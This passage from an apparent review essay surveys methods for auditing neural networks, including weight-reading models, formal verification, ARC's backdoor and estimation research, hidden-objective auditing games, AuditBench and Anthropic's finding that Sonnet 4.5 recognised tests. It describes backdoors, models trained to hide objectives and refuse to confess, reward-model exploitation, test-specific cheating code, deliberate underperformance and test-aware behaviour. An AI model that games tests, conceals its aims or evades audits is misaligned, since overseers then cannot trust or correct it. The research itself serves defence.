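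| An adapter that made a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a hidden keyword | 30 of 64 |

A guesser would get at least 7 out of 10 about 17% of the time, so the second row is no evidence of skill, as the team acknowledges. A guesser would get 23 or more out of 32 only about 1% of the time, but all 32 trials used the same four adapters, so they are much weaker evidence than trials on 32 different adapters would be. The perfect score in the first row likewise comes from ten readings of one poisoned model.

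Astra never found the keyword or worked out what any of the bad models did. It succeeded in the first row by detecting that a few special tokens, which almost never appear in ordinary text, had been trained in one model and looked untrained in the other. It mistook these tokens for the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish, which the team had drawn from the model's whole vocabulary. An attacker who made gibberish out of common words might leave no such trace.

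Astra also had the advantage of knowing that exactly one of the two models was bad and having a clean one for comparison. Someone auditing a new commercial model has only one file and doesn't know whether there is anything bad to find. However, an auditor would normally have tools and permission to run the model, which the team expects would help.

### Training a model to read weights

A language model trained specifically to read weights might do better. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained one with 3 billion parameters to read transformers with about 2,000. They first tried to teach it to predict a small network's output from its weights. On one block of the network, accuracy stuck at 45% because the model had learned to ignore the weights and use only the part of the input that passes straight through the block, a method that scores 45.1%.

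Kabra and colleagues got around the problem by having the language model carry out one multiplication by a weight matrix at a time, while ordinary code did everything in between. Together, the model and the code predicted the outputs of unfamiliar networks with 99% accuracy. Ordinary code could also do the multiplications, but the exercise showed that a language model can learn to use weights as input.

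They then trained a model to answer questions about a network's weights, such as whether one pathway was unusually strong. Its training examples included networks with harmless defects but none with a backdoor. The table compares how well its answers and a statistic the researchers designed by hand separated backdoored networks from clean ones. The score is the chance that a random backdoored network looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

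| Type of backdoor | Hand-made statistic | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, but trained to evade such statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Deliberately faint backdoor | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The statistic is excellent at detecting the attack it was built for but useless against two of the others. The trained reader's performance always falls between these extremes, which makes it preferable when nobody knows what kind of attack to expect.

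The reader's false alarm rate would be a problem in practice. In a test that used only first-position triggers, the setting that caught 94% of backdoored networks also flagged 20% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, this setting would raise around 200 false alarms for each backdoor it caught. Kabra and colleagues also say that the reader detects a backdoor's statistical side effects, not its mechanism, and that feeding in weights this way becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

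### Reading, guessing and calculating

A language model that correctly describes a network may have read the network's weights or guessed well. To try to distinguish the two, Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers, about 125,000 per classifier, and asked what the classifiers had learned to recognise.

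The language model did the arithmetic well. Ahmed had stopped training one network after three steps, and the model inferred that there had been about three. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it found that the four vehicle outputs (0, 1, 8 and 9) belonged together, apart from the six animal outputs. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. The model found the new grouping, but it named the outputs from the standard CIFAR-10 list, and every interpretation it gave of a pair was wrong.

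The model also labeled networks trained on pictures of fast food "CIFAR-10" and identified a classifier of satellite images as one trained on photographs of animals. These mistakes are dangerous in an audit because they sound well informed. A reader who sees that the model got the groupings right has good reason to trust the names too.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, asked whether an auditing model needs the weights at all. They trained networks on simulated patients to predict death after a brain haemorrhage and planted a relationship in some of them, such as a rise in risk when a certain laboratory value passed 6. Astra then had to describe what each network computed. In some runs it had only the weights as text. In others it had a calculator that held either the weights or only a function that returned the network's predictions.

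Astra recovered the planted relationship from text alone in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. It was unreliable at 3,457 weights, and wrote that it could not carry out the calculation it had planned. With the calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and gave no false positives in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. It did just as well when the calculator gave only predictions.

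This supports mathbabe's view that black-box auditing is fine, at least for networks like these. They have at most 20 inputs, their outputs change smoothly, and the planted relationships affect many patients, so a systematic set of queries will find those relationships. The study shows that computation matters more than many people assumed. But none of the networks had a planted trigger that affects only one patient in a million, so the study can't show that inspecting the weights adds nothing when the failure is rare.

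*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) did include triggers. Its networks, most of which have 433 parameters, apply four written rules to decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan should go to automated planning or to a physicist. The researchers planted flaws in 18 networks and gave Opus 5.5 the rules and the weights, without tools. It named the broken rule in all 15 networks that ignored a rule or applied a wrong threshold, but found the trigger in only one of the three networks that had one. With up to 150 test requests instead of the weights, it again found only one of the three triggers, in a different network.

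Opus 5.5 had the most trouble with healthy networks. Of the five it read, it cleared two, and it cleared a third only when the researchers forced it to answer, calling its verdict "a tentative reading of the weights, not a checked result." It wrongly judged the fourth to be faulty and proposed a repair that would have made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth.

Clearing a network also takes a discouraging number of tokens. The quicker of the two unforced clearances took about 115,000, or 266 for each parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would need about 270 trillion tokens, assuming the work grows only in proportion to the number of weights. When there was a flaw to find, however, larger networks did not take longer, and Opus 5.5 found the same ignored rule faster in networks with up to 4,801 parameters than in the small ones.

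An ordinary program was the best auditor for these networks. Nusrat and Nusrat wrote the four rules as code and compared each network's decisions with them on about 400,000 requests. The comparison separated every flawed network from every healthy one, and running all 21 networks took 0.4 seconds. This method was possible only because the specification was exact and the inputs were few.

### Who audits the auditing model

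The models that read weights in these studies are themselves neural networks that nobody has completely audited. They are also far larger than the networks they read. Kabra and colleagues used a reader with about 1.5 million times as many parameters as the network under study. Atkinson remarked in 2024 that every paper so far had applied a larger model to a smaller one, and doubted that the reverse was possible. Anyone who wants to audit the largest model this way has to trust a smaller reader or split the model into pieces, which may lose the interactions between them.

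When a language model reads weights, its confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. Goworek and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, game networks whose weights they had shuffled into nonsense. Its answer was "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight, with a median confidence of 80%.

Auditing models may also fail to follow the rules of the audit. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested five models on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing or writing weights. Software recorded each agent's calculations and looked for signs of cheating, such as training a network when the task forbade it. It flagged 39 of 312 runs, but no human has reviewed those runs yet, so some may be innocent. The models did well at reading small networks, and the best of them, GPT-6.1-sol, scored 0.93 out of 1. An auditor looking for dormant capabilities also needs to judge whether a network lacks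 a skill or has it blocked. On tasks that tested this, the Claude models scored about 0.5, which is what random guessing would give.

An auditing model sometimes follows its instructions in a way that defeats their purpose. Liu and Yang asked Astra to raise the predicted risk for one group of patients by 1.6 units and leave everyone else's unchanged. No edit can do this exactly because the network's output is smooth. Astra raised the predicted risk by 0.8 units for every patient, which minimizes the largest error but is useless because it treats both groups the same.

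Using one model to check another helps only if their mistakes differ. Goworek and colleagues used another agent to check whether their agents had obeyed the ban on running the network. Opus 5.5 and Astra also wrote most of the code for the study that evaluated them. There is no sign that this distorted the results, but Ken Thompson warned about this situation, in which the tool that would reveal a fault comes from the same source as the fault.

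A better safeguard is to ask for answers that something simpler can check. A short script could compare Opus 5.5's translation of the Breakout network with the network itself, state by state, so the team did not have to trust the translation. A stricter test of a description is to rebuild the network from it and see whether the copy still works. Nusrat and Nusrat tested all 49 deviations that the models claimed to have found. The researchers confirmed 37, judged 8 partly right and rejected 4.

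A verdict that a network is healthy is much harder to check, because it names no input on which to test the network. To make it checkable, the auditing model would have to supply a proof that covers every input and that a small, well-understood program can verify.

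## Proof, computational limits and estimates made from the weights

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. For a neural network, the verifier (itself a program) starts from the network Φ, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs S. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the problem, the verifier tries to show that

for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S

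A sound verifier never approves a false claim, and a complete one eventually determines whether each claim is true. Verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, so they sometimes end without an answer.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Each ReLU in a network is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once someone fixes which ones are on, the network is an ordinary linear formula, and standard methods can quickly determine whether its output can be unsafe. The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns, which can be as high as 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, in a network with 300 ReLUs.

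Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a specification is NP-complete. If someone proposes such an input, running the network once is enough to check it. But finding one is as hard as any problem whose answers are quick to check. The proof translates a famous problem of this kind, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause becomes

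y = 1 − relu(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 1 if any part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. A network can compute this for all n clauses and add the results, using a few more ReLUs to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

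This is a statement about the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs. They proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Their program could ignore many of the ReLUs and split the problem into cases only when necessary.

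### Proving a bound on the alarm

Most current verifiers calculate bounds, layer by layer, on the values each neuron can take. The temperature alarm from the first section has two hidden neurons, relu(x1 − x2) and relu(x2 − x1), and sounds when their sum exceeds 10. Suppose both sensors read between 20 and 28 degrees, and the verifier has to prove that the alarm stays silent.

1. The difference z = x1 − x2 lies between −8 and 8.
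2. Each neuron's activation therefore lies between 0 and 8.
3. The output therefore lies between 0 and 16.

The calculation is correct, but it proves nothing useful, because 16 is more than 10. It assumes that both neurons can reach 8 at once, which is impossible. The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If z is positive or zero, the second neuron is off and the output is at most 8. If z is negative, the first neuron is off and the output is again at most 8, which completes the proof.

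The verifier can also avoid the split by tracking how each neuron depends on z. In this range, relu(z) is at most (z + 8)/2, and relu(−z) is at most (−z + 8)/2. Adding these bounds cancels z and leaves exactly 8. The bounds are rarely this tight in deeper networks, so the best verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on networks with between 100 and 138 million parameters. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table gives some of its results.

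| Networks | Parameters | What has to hold | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice over ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety conditions everywhere in a bounded space of 2 to 6 dimensions | 12 of 12 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same label when one or more pixels of a given image change slightly | 18 of 18 |
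| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same label when any pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

When Katz and colleagues first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some took days and some never finished. Three programs have now settled all 186, taking no more than about two minutes on each. The number of parameters is clearly not the main obstacle, since the 138-million-parameter classifier was easier for the winning program to check than transformers with 76,000. Transformers contain operations that are more complicated than ReLUs and harder to bound.

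The set of inputs a result covers matters just as much. The result for VGGNet16 covers only tiny neighbourhoods around 18 images, so it gives almost no information about how the network handles other images. Only the small control networks have a proof covering every input they might encounter.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends this kind of verification to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Its method checks whether the predicted next word stays the same when the numbers that encode a prompt change by up to 0.002. It certified 54% of the prompts tested, but some of these certificates were unsound. A larger safety margin removed the errors and lowered the figure to 40%. A result that depends on a margin chosen this way is weaker evidence than a proof. Changes this small probably never turn one word into another, so each certificate covers only one real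 prompt.

Training can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier, trained for this purpose, that labels 83.5% of test photographs correctly. A verifier could certify that 66.0% of the photographs are labeled correctly and keep the same label when pixel values change by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) similarly argues against limiting how fast a transformer's output can change anywhere in its input space, because such limits weaken the attention mechanism and give guarantees too small to justify the loss.

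Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition's organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one for the winner. A program called Act, which finished tenth, reported that all 200 vision-transformer properties hold, 77 more than the winner could settle. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all cases with known violations, so the results don't establish whether Act is unusually good or has a bug. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round, so an answer very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

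The organisers' long-term goal is to require each "no violation" verdict to come with a proof that a separate program could check. Such proofs would matter even more for verifiers written by AI, such as the runner-up, Vibecheck. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, and it settled 3,108 questions with no recorded errors.

### Bounded inputs and Rice's theorem

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, published in 1953, as proof that nobody can fully audit an AI system. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, such as "it never outputs a negative number". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

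The theorem still allows an auditor to prove something about one particular program, as in the proof about the alarm. It doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether the code includes a tool for sending money. It also doesn't apply to a fixed network with a limit on the length of its input, because the number of possible inputs is finite and an auditor could in principle try them all.

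In practice, an auditor could not test every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that any sound method that only queries the model must, in the worst case, make as many queries as there are inputs. To do better, an auditor has to use the model's structure or restrict the inputs to a set structured enough to reason about as a whole.

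Rice's theorem does apply to a model that runs in a loop with unlimited memory. An AI agent may read its notes, act, write new notes and start again. With unlimited memory, a loop like this can carry out any computation, so deciding whether it will ever send a certain message can be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The Collatz program shows how hard that can be even when each step is trivial. A real agent has finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, but a single gigabyte of notes can be in 2^(8 billion) different states, far too many for an auditor to check one by one.

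An auditor can also approve only agents that come with a proof of safety. This policy would reject some safe agents, but it is consistent with Rice's theorem.

### Nobody has a formula for "deceptive"

A verifier needs the unsafe outputs as a formula. For ACAS Xu this is fairly easy, because the network has five numerical inputs and chooses between five pieces of advice. It is much harder for language. One of the competition's benchmarks starts from the rule that a chatbot must admit to being an AI when a user asks. Its designers turned the rule into geometry as follows:

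1. They collected sentences in which people ask whether they are talking to a robot, and generated rephrasings of each one.
2. A language model converted every sentence into a list of numbers.
3. For each question, they drew the smallest box that contained all its rephrasings.
4. The verifier had to show that a small classifier recognises every point in the box as that kind of question.

The benchmark treats questions about medical advice the same way. The winner settled all 1,080 properties and found that 662 were false. But even the 418 it proved true don't establish that a chatbot follows the rule. A user might phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers. The classifier also only recognises the question, so another part of the system has to answer it honestly.

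"Deceptive" has no formal definition that an auditor could check a model against. A formula that forbids false statements would also forbid fiction and honest mistakes, and it would allow true statements chosen to mislead. Deception also depends on what the user believes and on what the model has represented internally. An auditor could verify narrower rules, such as "the model never prints this password", but a system that obeys a long list of them may still deceive people in ways the list doesn't cover.

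### The dispute over provably safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable advanced AI. They hope that AI will extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and find a proof that the code meets a specification, so that people don't have to verify a huge network directly. The AI need not be trustworthy, because a simple program can check the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a broader version with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification in that model.

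Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, not about the physical world. To prove that an AI won't help to cause a pandemic, for example, someone would need an accurate model of biology and human behaviour, and detailed measurements of the world's current state. Dickson did not expect advances in AI to remove these obstacles soon.

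The case for automated proof is stronger now than it was in 2024, because AI agents produce new mathematics and an AI-written verifier came close to winning the competition. Progress on extracting code from networks is less encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra translated a Breakout network exactly, but that network had begun as a written strategy. Dickson's main objection still stands, because a better proof-finder does not supply the specification or the model of the world. Proof therefore looks most promising for components with narrow jobs, such as the code that decides which tools an agent may use.

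### A mechanism without its trigger

Even with a clear specification and all of a network's weights, an auditor may not be able to find an input that violates the specification. The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle network with about 2,500 linear layers that output 0 for almost any text, and asked people to work out what it did. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle.

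Alex saw at once that all the weights were whole numbers, so somebody had built the network by hand. The last two layers compared 16 numbers, v, with 16 stored numbers, x. For each pair they computed

relu(v − x − 1) − 2·relu(v − x) + relu(v − x + 1)

For whole numbers, this is 1 when v equals x and 0 otherwise. The final neuron added up the 16 results and subtracted 15, so it output 1 only if all 16 matched. Alex now knew which values the earlier layers had to produce, but not which text would produce them.

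He tried to solve for the text directly. Merging redundant neurons cut the problem from around two million nodes to 75,000, but an integer-programming solver still did not finish. He then used bound propagation, which showed that many neurons could take only a few values, and switched to a program that solves logic puzzles like 3-SAT. That program reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 and then got stuck.

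Alex made progress by asking what kind of function a puzzle designer would choose to defeat such a search. The layer widths repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function, a calculation that scrambles text into a short code and is very hard to reverse. He compared the network's internal values with several common hash functions, and MD5 matched. He later matched the neurons to the variables in the MD5 algorithm.

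Alex still didn't have the text. MD5 has 2¹²⁸ possible codes, so finding a text for an arbitrary one by guessing would take about 10²² years at a billion guesses per second. But Jane Street had hinted that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space, which made it guessable. Alex's first search used the 10,000 most common words and failed, but he found the answer with a longer word list.

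If Jane Street had chosen a long random password instead, Alex could have understood the network just as well and never found the trigger. An inspector who found the comparison with a stored hash could still reject the network, because such a comparison almost certainly means that there is a hidden trigger. But the comparison was easy to find because it was in the last two layers and the weights were whole numbers, and training is unlikely to produce such a tidy structure.

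The puzzle also had a bug that Jane Street did not know about. For texts longer than 32 characters, the network stored the length incorrectly and no longer computed MD5. An auditor who tested only short texts would have wrongly described the network as an implementation of MD5.

### Behaviour planted to escape inspection

Cryptographers have shown that, under widely held assumptions, someone can plant behaviour in some networks so that no feasible inspection will detect it, even with full access to the weights. This rules out a feasible audit method that works on every network, regardless of how its weights were produced.

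In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024), Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues at ARC studied when a defence against backdoors is possible. They describe a game in which an attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters a function so that it behaves differently on that trigger but the same almost everywhere else. A defender then receives a function and an input, and has to judge whether the input is a trigger.

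The defender can win if the function belongs to a class that is easy to learn from examples. The defender collects the function's outputs on other inputs, learns what it normally does and predicts its output on the suspicious input. If the prediction differs from the real output, the input is probably a trigger. With unlimited computing power, whether a defence exists depends essentially on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. When computing power is limited, a class that can be learned efficiently can still be defended efficiently, but efficient defence doesn't always require efficient learning. For decision trees of moderate size, defence is easier than learning.

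These results are encouraging for someone guarding a system in use, but they help less with an audit before release, because the defender needs to see the trigger. The results also require the attacker's method to work for a random trigger, but a real attacker may be able to choose a convenient one.

There is little reason to expect normal training to hide behaviour with cryptographic strength by accident, so a developer auditing its own model with a reliable training record can probably ignore the cryptographic result. But a customer who downloads weights from a stranger needs to consider it, because the file alone may not show whether someone altered it after training. Verifiers do well on many networks even though verification is NP-complete. In the 2026 competition, four programs settled all 100 questions in a benchmark made from 3-SAT puzzles.

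Networks can also be hard to audit without being deliberately obfuscated. ARC's 432-weight network came from ordinary training, and nobody has yet explained its accuracy.

### Estimating instead of proving

ARC's main research programme aims for good estimates instead of proof. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train the model to lower that estimate. Ordinary testing can't estimate the rate of very rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a trillion, a million random tests will almost certainly find no failures.

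An estimate based on a problem's structure can be much more sensitive to rare outcomes than one based on random sampling. In a 3-SAT puzzle, for example, each clause with three different variables rules out one-eighth of all possible assignments. If the clauses behave independently, a fraction of about (7/8)¹⁰⁰ of assignments, or 1.6 in a million, will satisfy a puzzle with 100 clauses. This calculation takes one line of arithmetic, whereas 10,000 random guesses would probably all fail and give an estimate of zero. The structural estimate is good on average for random puzzles, but it can be badly wrong for a puzzle designed to have no solutions.

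This is a mechanistic estimate, like the ones ARC tried to make for its small networks. Winer admits that the term has no clear definition and illustrates it by asking whether numbers below 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number. Sampling would suggest a 4% surplus of even cases among all the numbers. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the two cases are equally common and that one number's result is no evidence about another's. It therefore adds only the 40 extra even cases found, for a surplus of about 4 in 100 million.

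ARC conjectures that for any architecture and level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on random networks of that architecture. This is the average-case form of its matching sampling principle. Hilton and colleagues have developed methods that compete with sampling for several other random problems, including counting the solutions of 3-SAT puzzles.

The best result so far is for multilayer perceptrons, plain networks made of successive layers of neurons. For a wide network with random weights, ARC's estimator approximates the average output over normally distributed inputs more efficiently than sampling does. It uses cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution, such as its mean and variance. The estimator calculates the cumulants of each layer's activations from those of the layer before, starting with the inputs and ending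 at the output. Including more cumulants usually makes the estimate more accurate.

The alarm illustrates one step of this. Suppose its inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so their difference has mean 0 and variance 2. A ReLU that receives a normal input with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average output of σ/√(2π), which is 0.564 in this case. The alarm has two such neurons, so its average output is 1.128. This answer is exact, while an estimate from 10,000 random trials would typically be off by about 0.009. In a deep network, the inputs to later layers are only approximately normal, and the higher cumulants correct for the departure from normality.

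### What trained models still lack

The estimator works for random weights because they have no hidden coordination. In a trained network, thousands of neurons may work together to produce a behaviour that would not be apparent from any one of them. Winer warns that analysing neurons one at a time, on the grounds that no single neuron can be deceptive, would miss deception that lies in how they interact. The estimator needs advice about this structure, which ARC hopes to collect by watching training and recording the structure as it forms. This might also avoid the problem of obfuscated weights, because an observer would see the structure before anything could disguise it.

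This part of the plan is still very speculative. Winer describes many of the ideas as half-baked and writes that ARC doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type". In 2025, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raised the related problem of how to divide limited computation among all the things about a model that need explaining. It said that this seemed extremely hard and that nobody knew how to do it. A later reply says that ARC's plan has become much more concrete and no longer seems to need such a division. This progress is theoretical, and ARC has yet to demonstrate it on a trained network of any size.

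Another problem is that nobody has a formula for the prompts people send to a chatbot, so ARC has to learn about them from samples. Winer argues that this is acceptable because training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers, while nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. The argument is reasonable for ordinary users but fails for attackers, who choose prompts that cause failures. A model that fails on one in a trillion typical prompts might fail every time for someone who knows the trigger.

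Like a verifier, ARC needs a specification. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, it needs a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world, even if the function is too slow to use in practice. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. One difficulty is rewarding an AI for making the world better without also rewarding it for making the user think it has.

Mechanistic anomaly detection might reduce the need for such a function. The idea is to learn why a model normally does well, then flag any input on which the model seems to do well for a different reason. This could expose a deceptive answer without anyone having to define deception. But Winer writes that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models do well.

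## Partial audits of real models and what they found

No proof or mechanistic estimate yet covers a commercial language model, so auditors usually look for particular problems, such as a hidden aim or a habit of flattering users. Their success is hard to judge because nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's problems. Researchers therefore test auditors by planting a problem in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is.

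### The hidden-objective game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test of this kind, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in March 2025. They gave a model the aim of pleasing reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. They did this in three stages:

1. They trained the model on invented documents that described 52 flaws in reward models. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense.
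2. They trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws in its answers.
3. They trained it to conceal its objective when questioned.

The model also went on to exploit the other five flaws, although its training had not rewarded it for doing so. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

Four teams who knew nothing about this training had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages through an interface, and failed. Between them, the successful teams provoked odd behaviour in conversation, used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active, and searched the training data, where they found the explanation in the documents about reward models.

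The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show which of the two made the difference. The data was also unusually helpful, since a real model's training data is unlikely to include documents that explicitly describe its hidden objective.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) partly separated the two. Their tool uses two copies of the model. The first describes the activations from one point in the model in ordinary English, and the second is trained to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt version accurate. AI agents with this tool found the root cause of the behaviour of the model from the 2025 game more effectively than agents with other tools. They could find it even without the training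 data.

The descriptions are not fully reliable. The rebuilt activations capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, and the training does not directly reward true statements. For example, a description of a text about a royal dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. They therefore use the descriptions as leads, which they check by other means.

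### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single game with four teams gives little evidence of how often auditors succeed, and the teams can't play again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and used an AI agent to audit them. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

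The researchers trained four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. They trained half to imitate evasive answers and the other half with a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions and produced more secretive models.

The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must make ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if any of them is right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The table shows its success rate when it also had a white-box tool, averaged over five such tools.

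| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Effect of a white-box tool on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | KTO | Down 3.8 percentage points |

The best tools were black-box. In one, a helper model writes many fragments of text, the target continues each fragment outside the usual chat format, and the agent reads the results. This tool raised the overall success rate to 58.0%, and to more than 80% on models that had learned from documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and then been trained with KTO, no tool added more than 2.1 points.

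Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools made the agent worse at auditing by misleading it. One white-box tool pushes the target's activations in the direction associated with honesty, and the target then often admits to faults it doesn't have. The agent spent its time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the agent had good evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about coding.

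White-box tools helped with some behaviours. The agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. However, it identified the bias in 15 runs with two of the black-box tools.

These results probably understate what white-box access can achieve in general. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger auditor might make better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They cite another study, by Minder and colleagues, in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training. It inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model.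 Shone and Dunlap had some success with a similar comparison of individual neurons. A developer can always make such comparisons because it has the earlier versions of its models, but an outside auditor may have only the final one.

### What a clean result is worth

Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours themselves, so they can measure how often an audit misses them. Even the best tool missed the behaviour in 42% of runs, and the average miss rate across tools was 77.8% on the hardest type of model.

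Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor examines all 1,000 once with the best tool. The auditor finds 58 of the behaviours and misses 42. If there are no false alarms, 942 models get a clean result, and 42 of those have a hidden behaviour. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to 4.5%, or only to 8% with the miss rate for the hardest models. A positive finding is much more informative. If the auditor can reproduce the behaviour in front of other people, there is very little doubt that the model has it.

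Repeating the audit helps less than one might expect, because an auditor tends to miss the same things each time. If every run had an independent 22.2% chance of success, ten runs would all fail only 8% of the time. But for the model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent with chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, and at that rate ten runs would all fail about half the time. Using different tools helps more than repetition. In the *AuditBench* tests, transcripts prepared by Petri, an automated testing program, lowered the agent's overall success rate but more than doubled how often it caught the models that agree with mistaken users.

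Miss rates from planted behaviours may not carry over to real ones. The researchers planted each behaviour with a short period of extra training, which tends to leave clear traces, so problems that develop gradually over a full training run may be harder to find. The benchmark also has no problem-free models, so it can't show how often an auditor would report a problem in one. Since the agent always makes ten predictions, it would make ten false ones about a problem-free model, and somebody would have to check them all.

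### Inspecting released models

In 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Anthropic then inspected the model's internals and found that the result was misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

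Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector to check this. Researchers make one by running a model on contrasting pairs of texts, such as obvious tests and realistic requests, and taking the difference between the activations. Subtracting this vector from the model's activations makes it act less as if it were in a test. When the team did this, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time.

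The 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. The true figure could be higher, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, or lower, because steering can itself create problems, as the false confessions in *AuditBench* show. But the experiment gave Anthropic good reason to stop treating the 0% as evidence that the model was well aligned, and it would have had trouble learning this from the model's answers alone.

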